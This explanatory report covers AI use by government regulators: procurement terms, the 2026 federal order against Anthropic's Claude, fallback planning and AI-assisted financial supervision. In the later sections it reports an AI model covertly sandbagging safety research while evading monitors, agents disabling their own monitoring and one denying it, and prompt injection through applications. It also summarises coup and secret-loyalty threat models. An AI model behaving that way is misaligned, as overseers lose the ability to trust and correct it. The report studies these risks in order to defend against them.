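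A price clause protects the inspectorate only until the contract ends, after which the vendor can charge up to the cost of leaving. Suppose the licensing tool costs $100,000 a year, and replacing it would take six more officials at $80,000 each. If hiring them is the only alternative, the inspectorate would be better off paying anything up to $480,000 a year for the tool. If a rival offers a similar tool for $100,000 and switching costs $50,000, the vendor can charge at most about $150,000 in the first year. So the portability clause does more to hold the price down than the price clause, because it makes switching cheap.

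### M-25-22 and M-26-04

OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires US agencies to include some of these terms in contracts from solicitations issued since the start of October 2025, and in older contracts when they renew them. Agencies must guard against vendor lock-in with terms on portability, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. They must be able to monitor the system's performance and, if the use is high-impact, carry out M-25-21's safeguards. Vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent, and contracts should require them to give notice before adding new AI features.

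M-25-22 doesn't cover AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. The exclusion is reasonable for a spelling checker, but office software increasingly includes assistants that can summarise a licence file. An official could use one to do the licensing tool's job, even though the agency didn't buy the software as AI.

M-26-04 (December 2025) carries out an executive order by President Trump against what he calls "woke AI". It requires agencies that buy large language models to commit vendors by contract to two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Vendors must also provide a way for users to report bad outputs and supply basic documents, such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's design and limits. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and didn't fix the problem, the executive order makes the vendor pay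 to remove the system.

The documents will help any agency that wants to test a model. The principles are harder to apply. An agency can check whether a model gets facts about gas valves right, but reasonable people disagree about what counts as neutral, and a future administration may interpret the word very differently. A vendor could lose its contract over answers that have nothing to do with licensing, and the inspectorate would lose a tool that worked.

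### The order to stop using Claude

In 2026 US agencies found out what it is like to lose a supplier overnight. The Defense Department had told Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that it must allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Events then moved quickly:

- **27 February.** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. Within hours GSA removed the company from USAi and from its main purchasing list, and OPM blocked Claude.
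- **28 February to 3 March.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model, the Treasury announced that it was ending all use, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. The Defense Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- **26 March.** Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the order while the case continued. Her ruling took effect a week later.
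- **27 August.** Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She granted a permanent injunction.
- **25 September.** An appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld a separate designation under a different law by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude, reports Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.
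- **13 October.** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, still thought on 20 November that it probably would.

The two courts saw the risk differently. The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military work, but Lin found that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once it is running on defence systems, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

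For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out and civilian agencies can buy it. The Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July, and the Energy Department's top IT official said that "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). GSA ended Anthropic's $1 deal on the day of the order, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). By September the deal was running again, and GSA extended it to 31 October.

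How much the order disrupted each agency depended on what it had built. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that about 100 Treasury engineers who used Claude to write software moved easily to rival products. The State Department had designed its internal chatbot to run on several models, so it could switch. But the replacement was an older OpenAI model, and the chatbot's information then stopped at May 2024, according to TechRadar, which is a serious loss for a diplomat asking about a recent election. NASA had one Claude-based chatbot in a pilot and another in preparation, and it wasn't clear that either had another model to fall back on.

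Some agencies didn't know where they were using Claude. Veterans Affairs had it inside a security product from another company. FedScoop found mentions of Anthropic's tools in about half of the 20 agency inventories it checked, and the Treasury's wasn't one of them. The health department switched off Claude and days later told its divisions to work out which systems depended on it, a list they should already have had. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, a law firm's advice to contractors, recommends looking for the model inside other companies' software as well as in direct purchases, and checking that a replacement works before relying on it.

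This was a fairly easy test, because the publicly known civilian uses were mostly coding, drafting and summarising, and several were still trials. If a benefits agency had been using Claude to read disability claims, the same order could have delayed payments to people with no other income.

An agency also could not have counted on the courts to keep its tool available. Lin's first ruling took effect nearly five weeks after the order. That ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), also left agencies free to change suppliers for lawful reasons. No contract clause helps when the agency's own government bans the vendor.

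### Buying from a company you regulate

A second interruption followed in June, when the administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying that users might get round their safeguards. It lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, after the two sides agreed on new protections, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Meanwhile, parts of the government were reportedly using Mythos technology.

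A regulator that uses a product it oversees creates a legal problem for itself. Lin cited the government's continuing work with Anthropic on Mythos as evidence that it didn't really regard the company as a saboteur. A company facing a penalty over an unsafe product could similarly point out that the regulator uses the product every day.

Dependence can also make a regulator too lenient. If an agency needs a company's model to process its cases, its managers may hesitate to start an investigation that could damage the relationship. Conversely, a government that is a large customer can use its contracts to punish a company it has no legal grounds to penalise. Lin concluded that this had happened to Anthropic.

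Few inspectorates regulate AI companies, but the others can face the same conflict if the vendor of their licensing tool also sells software that helps operators write their applications. The vendor would know what the tool checks for, and its customers' applications might pass easily. The inspectorate could forbid the vendor to sell both products, or at least have officials read a sample of the applications written with its software.

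A regulator that oversees its own supplier should keep its purchasing staff separate from the staff who investigate the company, publish the contract, and never use the company's model to examine the company. It also needs a second supplier it could switch to within weeks. Fernández and colleagues note that some financial supervisors build tools in-house or run openly available models on their own computers, partly to avoid lock-in. A vendor can't withdraw a model the agency has downloaded, but the agency then needs engineers to run and update it. Judging by the job listings, many agencies don't have those engineers.

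### A fallback drill at the inspectorate

A fallback is a tested way of doing the work when the AI system is withdrawn or fails. The ranking tool is easy to replace for a while if the inspectorate saves the ranking every month. Inspectors can then work from the last saved list, though it will slowly go out of date and miss new sites.

The inspectorate needs people for licensing. It receives about 200 files a week, and each official has about 33 hours a week to work on them after leave and training.

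| Situation | Hours per file | Hours per week | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool working | 1 | 200 | 6 |
| No tool, officials in practice | 2 | 400 | 12 |
| No tool, officials out of practice | 3 | 600 | 18 |

Without the tool, the inspectorate's usual six officials can decide about 100 files a week, so the backlog grows by about 100 a week and reaches about 800 after eight weeks. It won't shrink when the tool comes back, because new files take up all of the officials' time even with the tool.

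The inspectorate could borrow six inspectors who know licensing. If each normally does two inspections a week, it would lose 96 inspections over the eight weeks. If it skipped the lowest-ranked sites on its list, where perhaps 20% have a serious breach, it would miss about 19 serious breaches.

It could instead let some files wait. Suppose 80 of the 200 are urgent, because they involve new sites or changes to dangerous processes, and the other 120 are routine renewals. At two hours each, the urgent files would take 160 of the six officials' 198 hours, leaving time for 19 renewals. If the law allows it, the inspectorate could briefly extend the other licences so that no business has to close because of a computer problem. At three hours each, the urgent files would take 240 hours, so the officials would fall behind even on those.

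So a short outage is manageable if the officials are in practice, and the practice is cheap. If they decide 600 files a year without the tool, or about two a week each, the extra hour per file adds up to roughly a third of one official's time. The files that the inspectorate holds back from the tool to measure its effect can serve both purposes. Nobody knows whether two a week is enough, which is one reason to run a drill:

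1. On an ordinary Monday, with only the managers warned, the named official cuts off the tool without help from the vendor.
2. For a week, officials decide the urgent files from the original documents, then as many renewals as they can.
3. They record the time each file takes, and anything else that stops working. They may find, for example, that the refusal letters take their wording from the tool, or that nobody can search the scanned plans without it.
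4. A second team rechecks the urgent decisions before any dangerous site opens.
5. The analyst runs the inspectorate's test files through another company's model, to see how long a switch would take and which mistakes the new model makes.
6. The inspectorate turns the tool back on, compares its recommendations with the week's decisions, and uses overtime or borrowed staff to clear the renewals that are left.

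If the urgent files take closer to three hours than two, the officials need more practice or the inspectorate needs a bigger reserve. One week's 80 urgent files are too few to measure the error rate precisely, but they are enough to show whether the officials can still do the job.

Agencies have more reason to practise working without AI than without their databases. They depend completely on those databases, and nobody spends a month practising without them, but a database is fairly easy to restore or replace with an identical copy, and officials can check it without being able to do its work. A replacement AI model will make different mistakes from the old one, and somebody has to be able to recognise them.

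The objection is stronger for large agencies. The benefits agency that uses a model on 100,000 disability claims a year would need about 120 officials to decide them all by hand at two hours each, and no legislature will pay to keep that many on staff in case of an outage. Such an agency should keep a second model tested and ready, and enough practised officials to handle urgent claims, such as those from people who are dying or about to lose their homes.

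## What changes when AI systems do the supervising?

In the uses described so far, AI mostly prepares work for officials, by ranking sites or reading files. In a supervisory role, it would watch regulated firms, officials or other AI systems and decide when to intervene. Financial regulators have published the most about moving AI towards this role.

### What financial supervisors run now

Financial supervisors mostly use AI tools to help people find and read information. In an October 2025 speech, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, described Agora, which brings supervisors' data together, and Athena, which searches millions of pages of documents and summarises them. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses predictive AI to give its enquiry staff information while they work, and is trying out language models in authorisation and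 supervision. A-Team Insight reports that other FCA tools look for possible scam websites and sort them for follow-up.

Some authorities report large time savings. Fernández and colleagues describe a tool that Italy's market regulator uses to look for misleading environmental claims in bond documents. It cut the analysis from four hours to ten minutes. At an unnamed central bank, an agent that identifies a firm's main risks and suggests next steps cut a week's review to less than a day. Neither figure measures how accurate the tool was. Agents in supervision are still mostly experimental, and they tend to guide inspectors rather than make decisions.

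*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities. About half had not gone beyond exploring AI, a third were running pilots, and a fifth had gone further. The most common supervisory use was market surveillance. Of the authorities that do this work, 31% had an AI tool in pilot or full use, but only 9% had fully deployed one. For screening licence applications, the share with a tool in pilot or full use was 14%.

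Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) gives a more dramatic picture, with about three-quarters of supervisors using AI, up from 24% a year earlier. It covers only 35 institutions, and their most common uses are summarising and preparing documents. An authority whose staff summarise reports with a chatbot counts as a user even if it has no AI for detecting misconduct.

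Financial authorities often lack rules for the AI tools they use in supervision. Resch's *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems* cites a 2025 survey in which 37% of authorities had no formal governance or ethical framework for these tools, and only 6% carried out regular ethical audits. The 37% may overstate the problem, because about a third of the authorities weren't exploring AI and may have had nothing to govern. It is harder to justify how few carried out audits. The FCA does better than most because it requires an independent evaluation of every use before deployment.

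The FCA may also go further than most regulators. *The Mills Review*, which it published in July 2026, calls an "Agentic Supervisory Model" necessary for detecting risks across the whole financial system. Under this model, agents would sort firms' submissions and exchange information with firms' own agents, and reports would arrive continuously instead of every few months. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* explains that people would still advise the agents or approve their proposals, rather than merely observe them. The FCA has not yet decided whether to adopt the model, which is one of seven recommendations it has put to its board and executives.

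### Are people too slow to supervise?

Danielsson argues in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* that supervisors without AI will lose control of the next crisis. The first bank to sell or withdraw in a crisis loses least, and AI lets banks act faster than any person could. The banks' systems also react to one another's visible actions. Many come from the same few vendors, learn from overlapping data and pursue similar goals, so they will tend to act the same way. A crisis that once took days or weeks could be over in minutes or hours. On ordinary days these systems would smooth out small price movements, so supervisors might see reassuring figures while the risk of an extreme fall grew.

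Danielsson therefore wants authorities to build their own AI and link it directly to the banks' systems to test how those systems would respond to a shock. He also suggests automated facilities that could release cash to banks before their AI systems start a run.

Much of this is a forecast. More than 85% of the large banks that the ECB supervises use AI in some form, but much of that AI could never start a panic. Bank runs are already fast without AI. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day.

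That failure also shows that detecting problems faster doesn't ensure that supervisors get them fixed. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed, and that supervisors had not made it fix its problems quickly enough. They had had months to act, so an instant alarm on the last day would have added little to the warnings already on file.

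When a response must come within seconds, a simple rule may be enough. American stock exchanges automatically pause trading if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. The rule is public in advance and doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

The amount of material supervisors have to cover is a better reason to use AI than speed. *AI for Risk-Based Supervision* (Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues, 2025) points out that no authority can assess every risky activity at every institution, so supervisors have to choose which to assess. Some market abuse can also be seen only by comparing trades across many firms, and no team of officials can read all those trades.

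But a system that checks everything produces a lot of alerts. Suppose it checks a million trades a day, 100 of which are abusive. If it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one honest trade in a thousand, about 1,000 of its 1,090 alerts, or 92%, will be false. Checking them all at half an hour each would take more than 70 full-time officials. An authority that can't spare 70 people will be tempted to have a second AI system close the alerts that look harmless. As A-Team Insight observes, an agent that closes alerts has more authority than one that summarises them, even if both use the same model.

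The usual objection to adopting AI quickly is that a regulator's mistakes do more harm than a firm's. In FinregE's *A strategic blueprint for safe AI adoption in financial supervision*, the head of a company that runs the FCA's online rulebook writes that "a hallucination in a regulatory enforcement action costs legitimacy". The company sells such rulebooks as the remedy, so it has an interest in raising this concern. World Bank staff, writing in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance report, have less of a stake. After talking to many authorities in developing economies, they warn that relying too much on AI could severely weaken supervision and damage an authority's reputation. Bank supervisors have a particular reason to be careful, because a false public claim that a bank is short of cash can start a run on it.

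The two sides are mostly talking about different tasks. Speed helps when detecting suspicious patterns, and a false alarm takes up half an hour of an official's time. A fine requires evidence, reasons and a hearing, and it can wait a month. Decisions such as whether to freeze an account or lend to a failing bank are harder, because both mistakes and delays can do serious damage.

### Firms will learn to satisfy the model

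Regulated firms have always studied their supervisors, and some hire former examiners to do it. If a supervisor uses an AI model, a firm with a copy of that model, or one that behaves similarly, can also test a thousand drafts of the same report on it and pick the one that raises the least concern, which no firm can do with a human examiner.

Suppose the invented inspectorate's licensing tool wrongly approves 10% of unsafe applications. An operator with an unsafe site could, without lying, write 20 versions of its application and test them on a similar model. If each version had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real versions would resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower. Still, the 10% error rate that the inspectorate measured on old files would no longer apply to the files it receives.

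Companies already appear to adapt their official filings to the software that processes them. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, found that American companies whose filings were likely to have many machine readers made them easier for software to process. After researchers published a list of words that count as negative in finance, those companies also used the listed words less. They were probably writing mainly for investors' software, but a regulator's model would process the same kind of document, and companies would have even more reason to tailor their filings to it.

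Danielsson's proposals are exposed to the same problem. If an authority's AI keeps testing a bank's AI, the bank can learn from the tests what the authority worries about. If banks' systems learn that a fall of a certain size releases public money, the banks may keep less cash of their own.

Resch adds the risk of prompt injection, in which text inside a document acts as an instruction to the model reading it. An applicant can then use an application to attack the supervisor's system as well as mislead it.

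Keeping the model secret helps for a while, but the agency also has to give reasons for its decisions, and firms can learn from those. A better defence is to rely on evidence the firm did not write. The inspectorate could get gas-test results directly from the laboratory, and a bank supervisor could compare a bank's report with payment records. Random visits also help, because inspectors can check for leaking tanks themselves instead of relying on the operator's account.

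### One mistake in every case

Suppose 200 of the inspectorate's 10,000 licence files involve an unusual kind of gas tank. If one of its six officials misunderstands the rule on these tanks, that official will get about 33 decisions wrong. A colleague who takes over some of the files may well notice the mistake. If an AI system decides the files and misunderstands the rule, it will get all 200 wrong in the same way, with no disagreement between officials to reveal the mistake.

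A single system is also easier to correct. Once someone finds the mistake, the inspectorate can fix it everywhere and rerun all 200 files, whereas retraining six people takes longer and may not work for all of them. So a shared mistake does the most harm when it stays hidden for long or its effects can't be reversed.

In finance, a shared mistake can also be self-fulfilling. If a supervising model wrongly classifies one type of loan as dangerous and every bank has to cut back on it at once, borrowers who could have refinanced will default, and the losses will seem to confirm the classification.

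### Do two checks count as two?

The obvious way to catch an AI system's mistakes is to have another system check it, but both may make the same mistakes. Auditors who use AI also face this risk, which can be measured.

If each checker misses 10% of faulty files, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But suppose the second checker misses 70% of the files that the first one misses. Then the share that gets past both is

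P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed) = 0.10 × 0.70 = 7%.

The table applies this to 1,000 faulty files. The first checker always misses 100 of them and catches 900.

| Second checker | Misses among the first's 100 misses | Misses among the 900 the first caught | Its own miss rate | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, unrelated mistakes | 10 | 90 | 10% | 10 |
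| Equally good, similar mistakes | 70 | 30 | 10% | 70 |
| Much weaker, unrelated mistakes | 40 | 360 | 40% | 40 |

The first two alternatives have the same miss rate, so an agency that tests each checker separately can't tell them apart, although one lets through seven times as many faulty files as the other. The much weaker checker also does better than the strong one whose mistakes are similar to the first system's. The weaker checker might be an official who catches only 60% of faults but can't be swayed by the first system's conclusion because they decide each file without seeing it.

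It is plausible that when one language model fails as a checker, a second would fail as much as 70% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using a different measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of questions, this happened 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so buying the second checker from another vendor helps less than one would hope.

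Other studies tested models that judge other models' work. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two answers was better more than 80% of the time, roughly as often as people agreed with each other. But its verdict could change with the order of the answers, and it tended to prefer longer ones. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models rated their own summaries too favourably, and that the better a model could recognise its own writing, the more it favoured that writing. These models are now old, and choosing the better chatbot answer is very different from examining a bank, but the results are a reason to test newer models for the same faults.

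A supervisor may well use the same model as the firms it oversees. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms and 48% of regulators used OpenAI's models. If those choices were unrelated, a regulator and a firm picked at random would both use OpenAI's models about 36% of the time. The survey counts any use, such as drafting letters, so it doesn't show how often a regulator has examined a firm's decisions with the model that made them. The ECB has warned that banks often get their generative models from a few companies outside the EU.

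Suppose a bank's model underrates the risk of lending to restaurants with short leases. A supervisor that checks the loans with the same model may find nothing wrong. It may get the same result at ten other banks that use the model, and take the agreement as evidence that the loans are sound. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the danger to the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them. Gong's framework is theoretical, but this example is consistent with it.

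Supervisors who look at firms one at a time can't see this kind of risk. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, describe this as one of the review's main conclusions. Yet only 5% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey collect data on whether AI is making markets move together, and 57% have no plans to start within two years. They could start by asking each firm which model it uses for which decisions, which would take little effort.

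An agency can measure overlap by giving both checkers the same files with known faults and counting how many both miss. The test needs a lot of files. If the first checker misses 20 of 200 faulty files and the second misses 14 of those 20, the measured overlap is 70%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

### Will the system do the job faithfully?

A system can also fail to report a fault that it is able to find. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as research to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

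The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

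Parts of these findings don't carry over to a regulator. The tasks in the November study were AI research, and some, such as teaching models to evade monitors, could raise doubts that checking a bank's accounts would not. The 10% and 16% come from coding tasks and don't measure how many breaches a supervising system would miss. Two cases of weakened monitoring are not enough to establish a rate. An agent that can read firms' reports but has no access to the regulator's own controls could not weaken those controls, even if it were inclined to.

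The more relevant finding is that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, even though OpenAI had built the model. Staff had noticed signs of it, but the size of the gap became clear from comparing matched tasks. An agency that buys its model would probably see less. If a supervising system closed an alert with a plausible note, the file would look like any other closed alert. The contrast between the two models also means that good behaviour in one version is weak evidence about the next.

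Human supervisors can also betray their agency's trust, by taking bribes or going easy on a bank they hope to work for. An AI system has no career to protect, and an agency can record everything the system does. But Danielsson observes that fines and damaged reputations do not deter a bank's algorithm. The same is true of a supervisor's algorithm. An agency can discipline a careless examiner and expect others to be more careful, but with an AI system it has to rely on monitoring the system's behavior and making certain actions impossible.

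### What a system should have to show first

Suppose the agent that would close harmless alerts about market abuse were to handle all 1,090 alerts a day. Each problem above suggests something the authority should ask for before allowing this.

1. **It finds what people find.** Experienced officials decide 2,000 alerts afresh without seeing the agent's answers. About 165 of these would be real abuse. That is enough to tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 20%, though not from one of 12%.
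2. **It holds up when firms prepare for it.** A test team with a similar model tries to get abusive trades past the agent. The authority judges the agent by its miss rate after this attempt.
3. **It doesn't share the other checks' mistakes.** Staff measure the overlap with the system that raised the alerts, and with any system that will review the agent's work. If the overlap is high, they don't count the extra check as a safeguard.
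4. **It works equally hard on every case.** Staff give it pairs of files that differ only in whom they concern or why the authority wants the work done. One file might concern an ordinary bank and its twin the company that built the agent. The files should look like live cases, since a system that can recognise a test may behave differently in one.
5. **Staff can trace and undo its mistakes.** In a drill, they pick one wrong reason for closing alerts, find every alert the agent closed for that reason, and reopen them within a day.
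6. **It has no access to its own controls.** Other people hold the logs, the monitoring and the off switch, and the agent has no permission to change them.

Passing would qualify only that version of the agent, and only to close that kind of alert, not to accuse a trader.

Even if the agent shows no lapse in 300 pairs of files, the true rate could be about 1%, or about 11 lapses a day across 1,090 alerts. Officials therefore have to keep reopening a random sample of closed alerts for as long as the agent is in use. Checking 50 a day would take three or four people, compared with more than 70 to check them all.

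One could fairly object to the first test that many human examiners would fail it and are never asked to take it. If the agent misses fewer abuses than the current staff, keeping it out protects people whose abuses it would have caught, so the authority should test its staff on the same alerts to compare. Examiners might fail the other tests too, but those can reasonably be stricter for the agent because it would decide every alert, while an examiner who makes mistakes affects a few dozen a week and works beside colleagues who may notice.

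## Should a government AI system refuse an unlawful order?

A supervising agent could pass every test of whether it does its job faithfully and still be dangerous, because a minister might order it to do something unlawful. Human officials can resist such an order in several ways, but an AI system can resist only in the ways its designers build in.

### The check that officials provide

An official who receives an unlawful order can object, ask for it in writing, work slowly, resign, or tell an inspector general or a newspaper. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) gives several reasons for US officials to do so. The law protects them from punishment at work for refusing to break it, a later administration could prosecute them for obeying, and they have their own moral commitments. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu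 Ghraib because insiders spoke up. By default, none of these reasons applies to an AI agent, and its makers will design it to keep government secrets.

Human officials take time to carry out an order, which also gives courts time to block it. If AI agents cancel 50,000 permits overnight, a judge who blocks the policy the next morning is too late to prevent the cancellations.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, draw on earlier work to argue that a bureaucracy is stable partly because its staff have varied moral outlooks and correct one another. Suppose one official in ten would refuse a particular unlawful order. In an office of 30 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). If 30 copies of one model do the work instead, probably either all or none will refuse.

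Officials who resist an unlawful policy often fail to stop it. Government lawyers warned that Robodebt might be unlawful, and it went ahead anyway. Officials can also use the same methods to obstruct lawful policies that people voted for, so replacing them with AI systems that always obey would have some advantages.

### Law-following AI, premise by premise

*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes building a replacement for this check into the AI itself. The argument has five premises:

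1. AI agents will eventually do anything an expert can do at a computer. That includes acts that would be crimes if a person did them, such as hacking a rival's email.
2. Loyalty doesn't make an agent lawful. An agent built only to serve its principal, the person it works for, will treat the law as a risk to manage, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. The article calls such systems "AI henchmen".
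3. The law can impose duties on something that has no rights. An AI agent can read a statute, work out whether an action would break it, and act differently. The article would therefore treat it as a "legal actor", which has duties but need not be a legal person. If a knife could sense an imminent murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.
4. Because people design AI agents, the law can require lawful designs instead of only punishing someone afterwards. Human agents already have no duty to obey unlawful instructions, and states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes.
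5. The need is greatest in government, where punishment afterwards is weakest.

One problem with the third premise is that many offences depend on intent, and people disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything. The article suggests that courts could infer intent from the agent's instructions and its written reasoning, as they infer a person's intent from circumstances. Alternatively, legislators could define offences for AI agents by what the agent does and what a reasonable person with the same information would have expected to happen.

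To refuse properly, an agent has to find the relevant law, judge how likely an act is to break it, and decline even if its principal insists. It also has to avoid unlawful shortcuts to lawful goals. The article gives priority to constitutional law, the central parts of criminal law and basic rules against harming others, rather than requiring perfect obedience to every law. It would let agents take some legal risks and consult lawyers in hard cases. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter leave open whether an agent should also report its principal.

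The article illustrates the fifth premise with a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by secretly stopping his medicine, which permanently damages his sight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, he may have nobody to sue. The system isn't a person under the relevant statute, the state is immune, and the medical staff were following what looked like a doctor's note. Penalties are also not a reliable deterrent for the system itself, as *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also notes.

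O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if there is proof that they follow the law. They hold this view strongly for surveillance, investigation, prosecution, policing and prisons, but take no firm position on private companies. Their proposal would cover a tax or licensing agency that investigates people, but probably not an agent that writes leaflets for national parks.

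### Two forecasts of concentrated power

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) predicts that AI will strengthen the US president in five ways. Constant AI-driven threats could make emergency powers permanent. Automated surveillance could let the government enforce every law against everyone. Personalised messages could drown out critics, and secret military systems could act before Congress hears about them. Finally, AI could let the president control decisions throughout the bureaucracy.

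The second and fifth would affect regulators most. Legislators often set harsh penalties because they expect officials to overlook trivial breaches. If agents could check all the hypothetical inspectorate's sites every day, operators would face fines the legislature never expected anyone to collect.

For the fifth, Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to clear their decisions with it, even ones as small as a permit to build on a wetland. White House staff would show the president a sample of the model's decisions and use the president's responses to correct it. Presidents have long claimed authority over the whole executive branch, but no one person could supervise nearly three million employees.

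Goldsmith, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a model could reliably learn a president's wishes, especially when they change, or that the government is competent to build such a system within a few years. He also points out that officials learn things from arguing with one another that aren't in any record of the president's views. Rozenshtein replies that the model only has to represent the president better than the current bureaucracy does, and that even a 10% more powerful presidency would matter. This modest version of the argument is more convincing. A model that scores every asylum application would be easy to build, and a president could adjust it to refuse more people or fewer.

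Rozenshtein says he is surer of his diagnosis than of his remedies. These include requiring Congress to authorise powerful government systems, creating an inspector general for AI, trying law-following AI, and reconsidering the constitutional theory that the president must control the entire executive branch. He has since joined Anthropic's technical staff, according to LawAI, the research institute where O'Keefe and Winter work.

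*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a small group could use more capable AI systems to seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. People at an AI company could give its systems secret loyalties that survive security tests. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the best systems for hacking, weapons design and strategy. There is no past case against which to test these arguments.

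Besides refusal, it recommends that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to the most capable ones. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading AI projects, and buy critical systems from several suppliers.

Law-following AI would help much more against a coup than against most of the mechanisms Rozenshtein describes. Seizing power is plainly illegal, so law-following agents should refuse to take part. But he argues that his five mechanisms fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine. A law-following agent would fine every operator for every late form, since the law allows it. Only legislators or courts can prevent that, by changing the law.

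### When the law is unclear

Most disputed orders in a regulatory agency are about whether a statute permits something, and lawyers can argue both sides, so refusal is harder to defend than it would be for an order to murder a rival. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, adds that an agent following the letter of the law may find loopholes that defeat the law's purpose. An agent that follows the spirit of the law has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the arguments about values that its designers hoped to avoid.

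*Law-Following AI* suggests that an agent could assess legality by predicting what a court would decide, assuming that nobody bribes the judge or hides evidence. But many rules that bind the executive never reach a court. The US president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers, and the article leaves open whether an agent could reject one.

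Defenders of refusal can fairly answer that human officials face the same uncertainty and still refuse flagrantly unlawful orders. An agent could do the same and send doubtful orders to a lawyer. This would be useful, but it would miss abuses that come with official assurances that they are lawful. Cabinet was told in the proposal for Robodebt that the scheme needed no new legislation, and an agent that accepted this would have sent out the debt notices.

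Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent may obey the law only in tests, and therefore recommends continued monitoring and limits on what the agent can do. An agent that objects to an order should say so openly instead of quietly doing worse work, as OpenAI's model did.

### Who would be overruling whom?

Goldsmith asks why presidential control would be bad, given that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. Refusal by an AI system seems even harder to justify than refusal by an official, because a company chose how to train the system, so that company's reading of the law could end up governing every ministry that buys its model. A single judge's ruling could also change how thousands of AI agents behave at once.

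A US presidential memorandum of June 2026, quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), calls for national security AI to be "steerable, and controllable" and to operate in accordance with applicable laws. These requirements conflict when the person controlling the system gives it an unlawful order.

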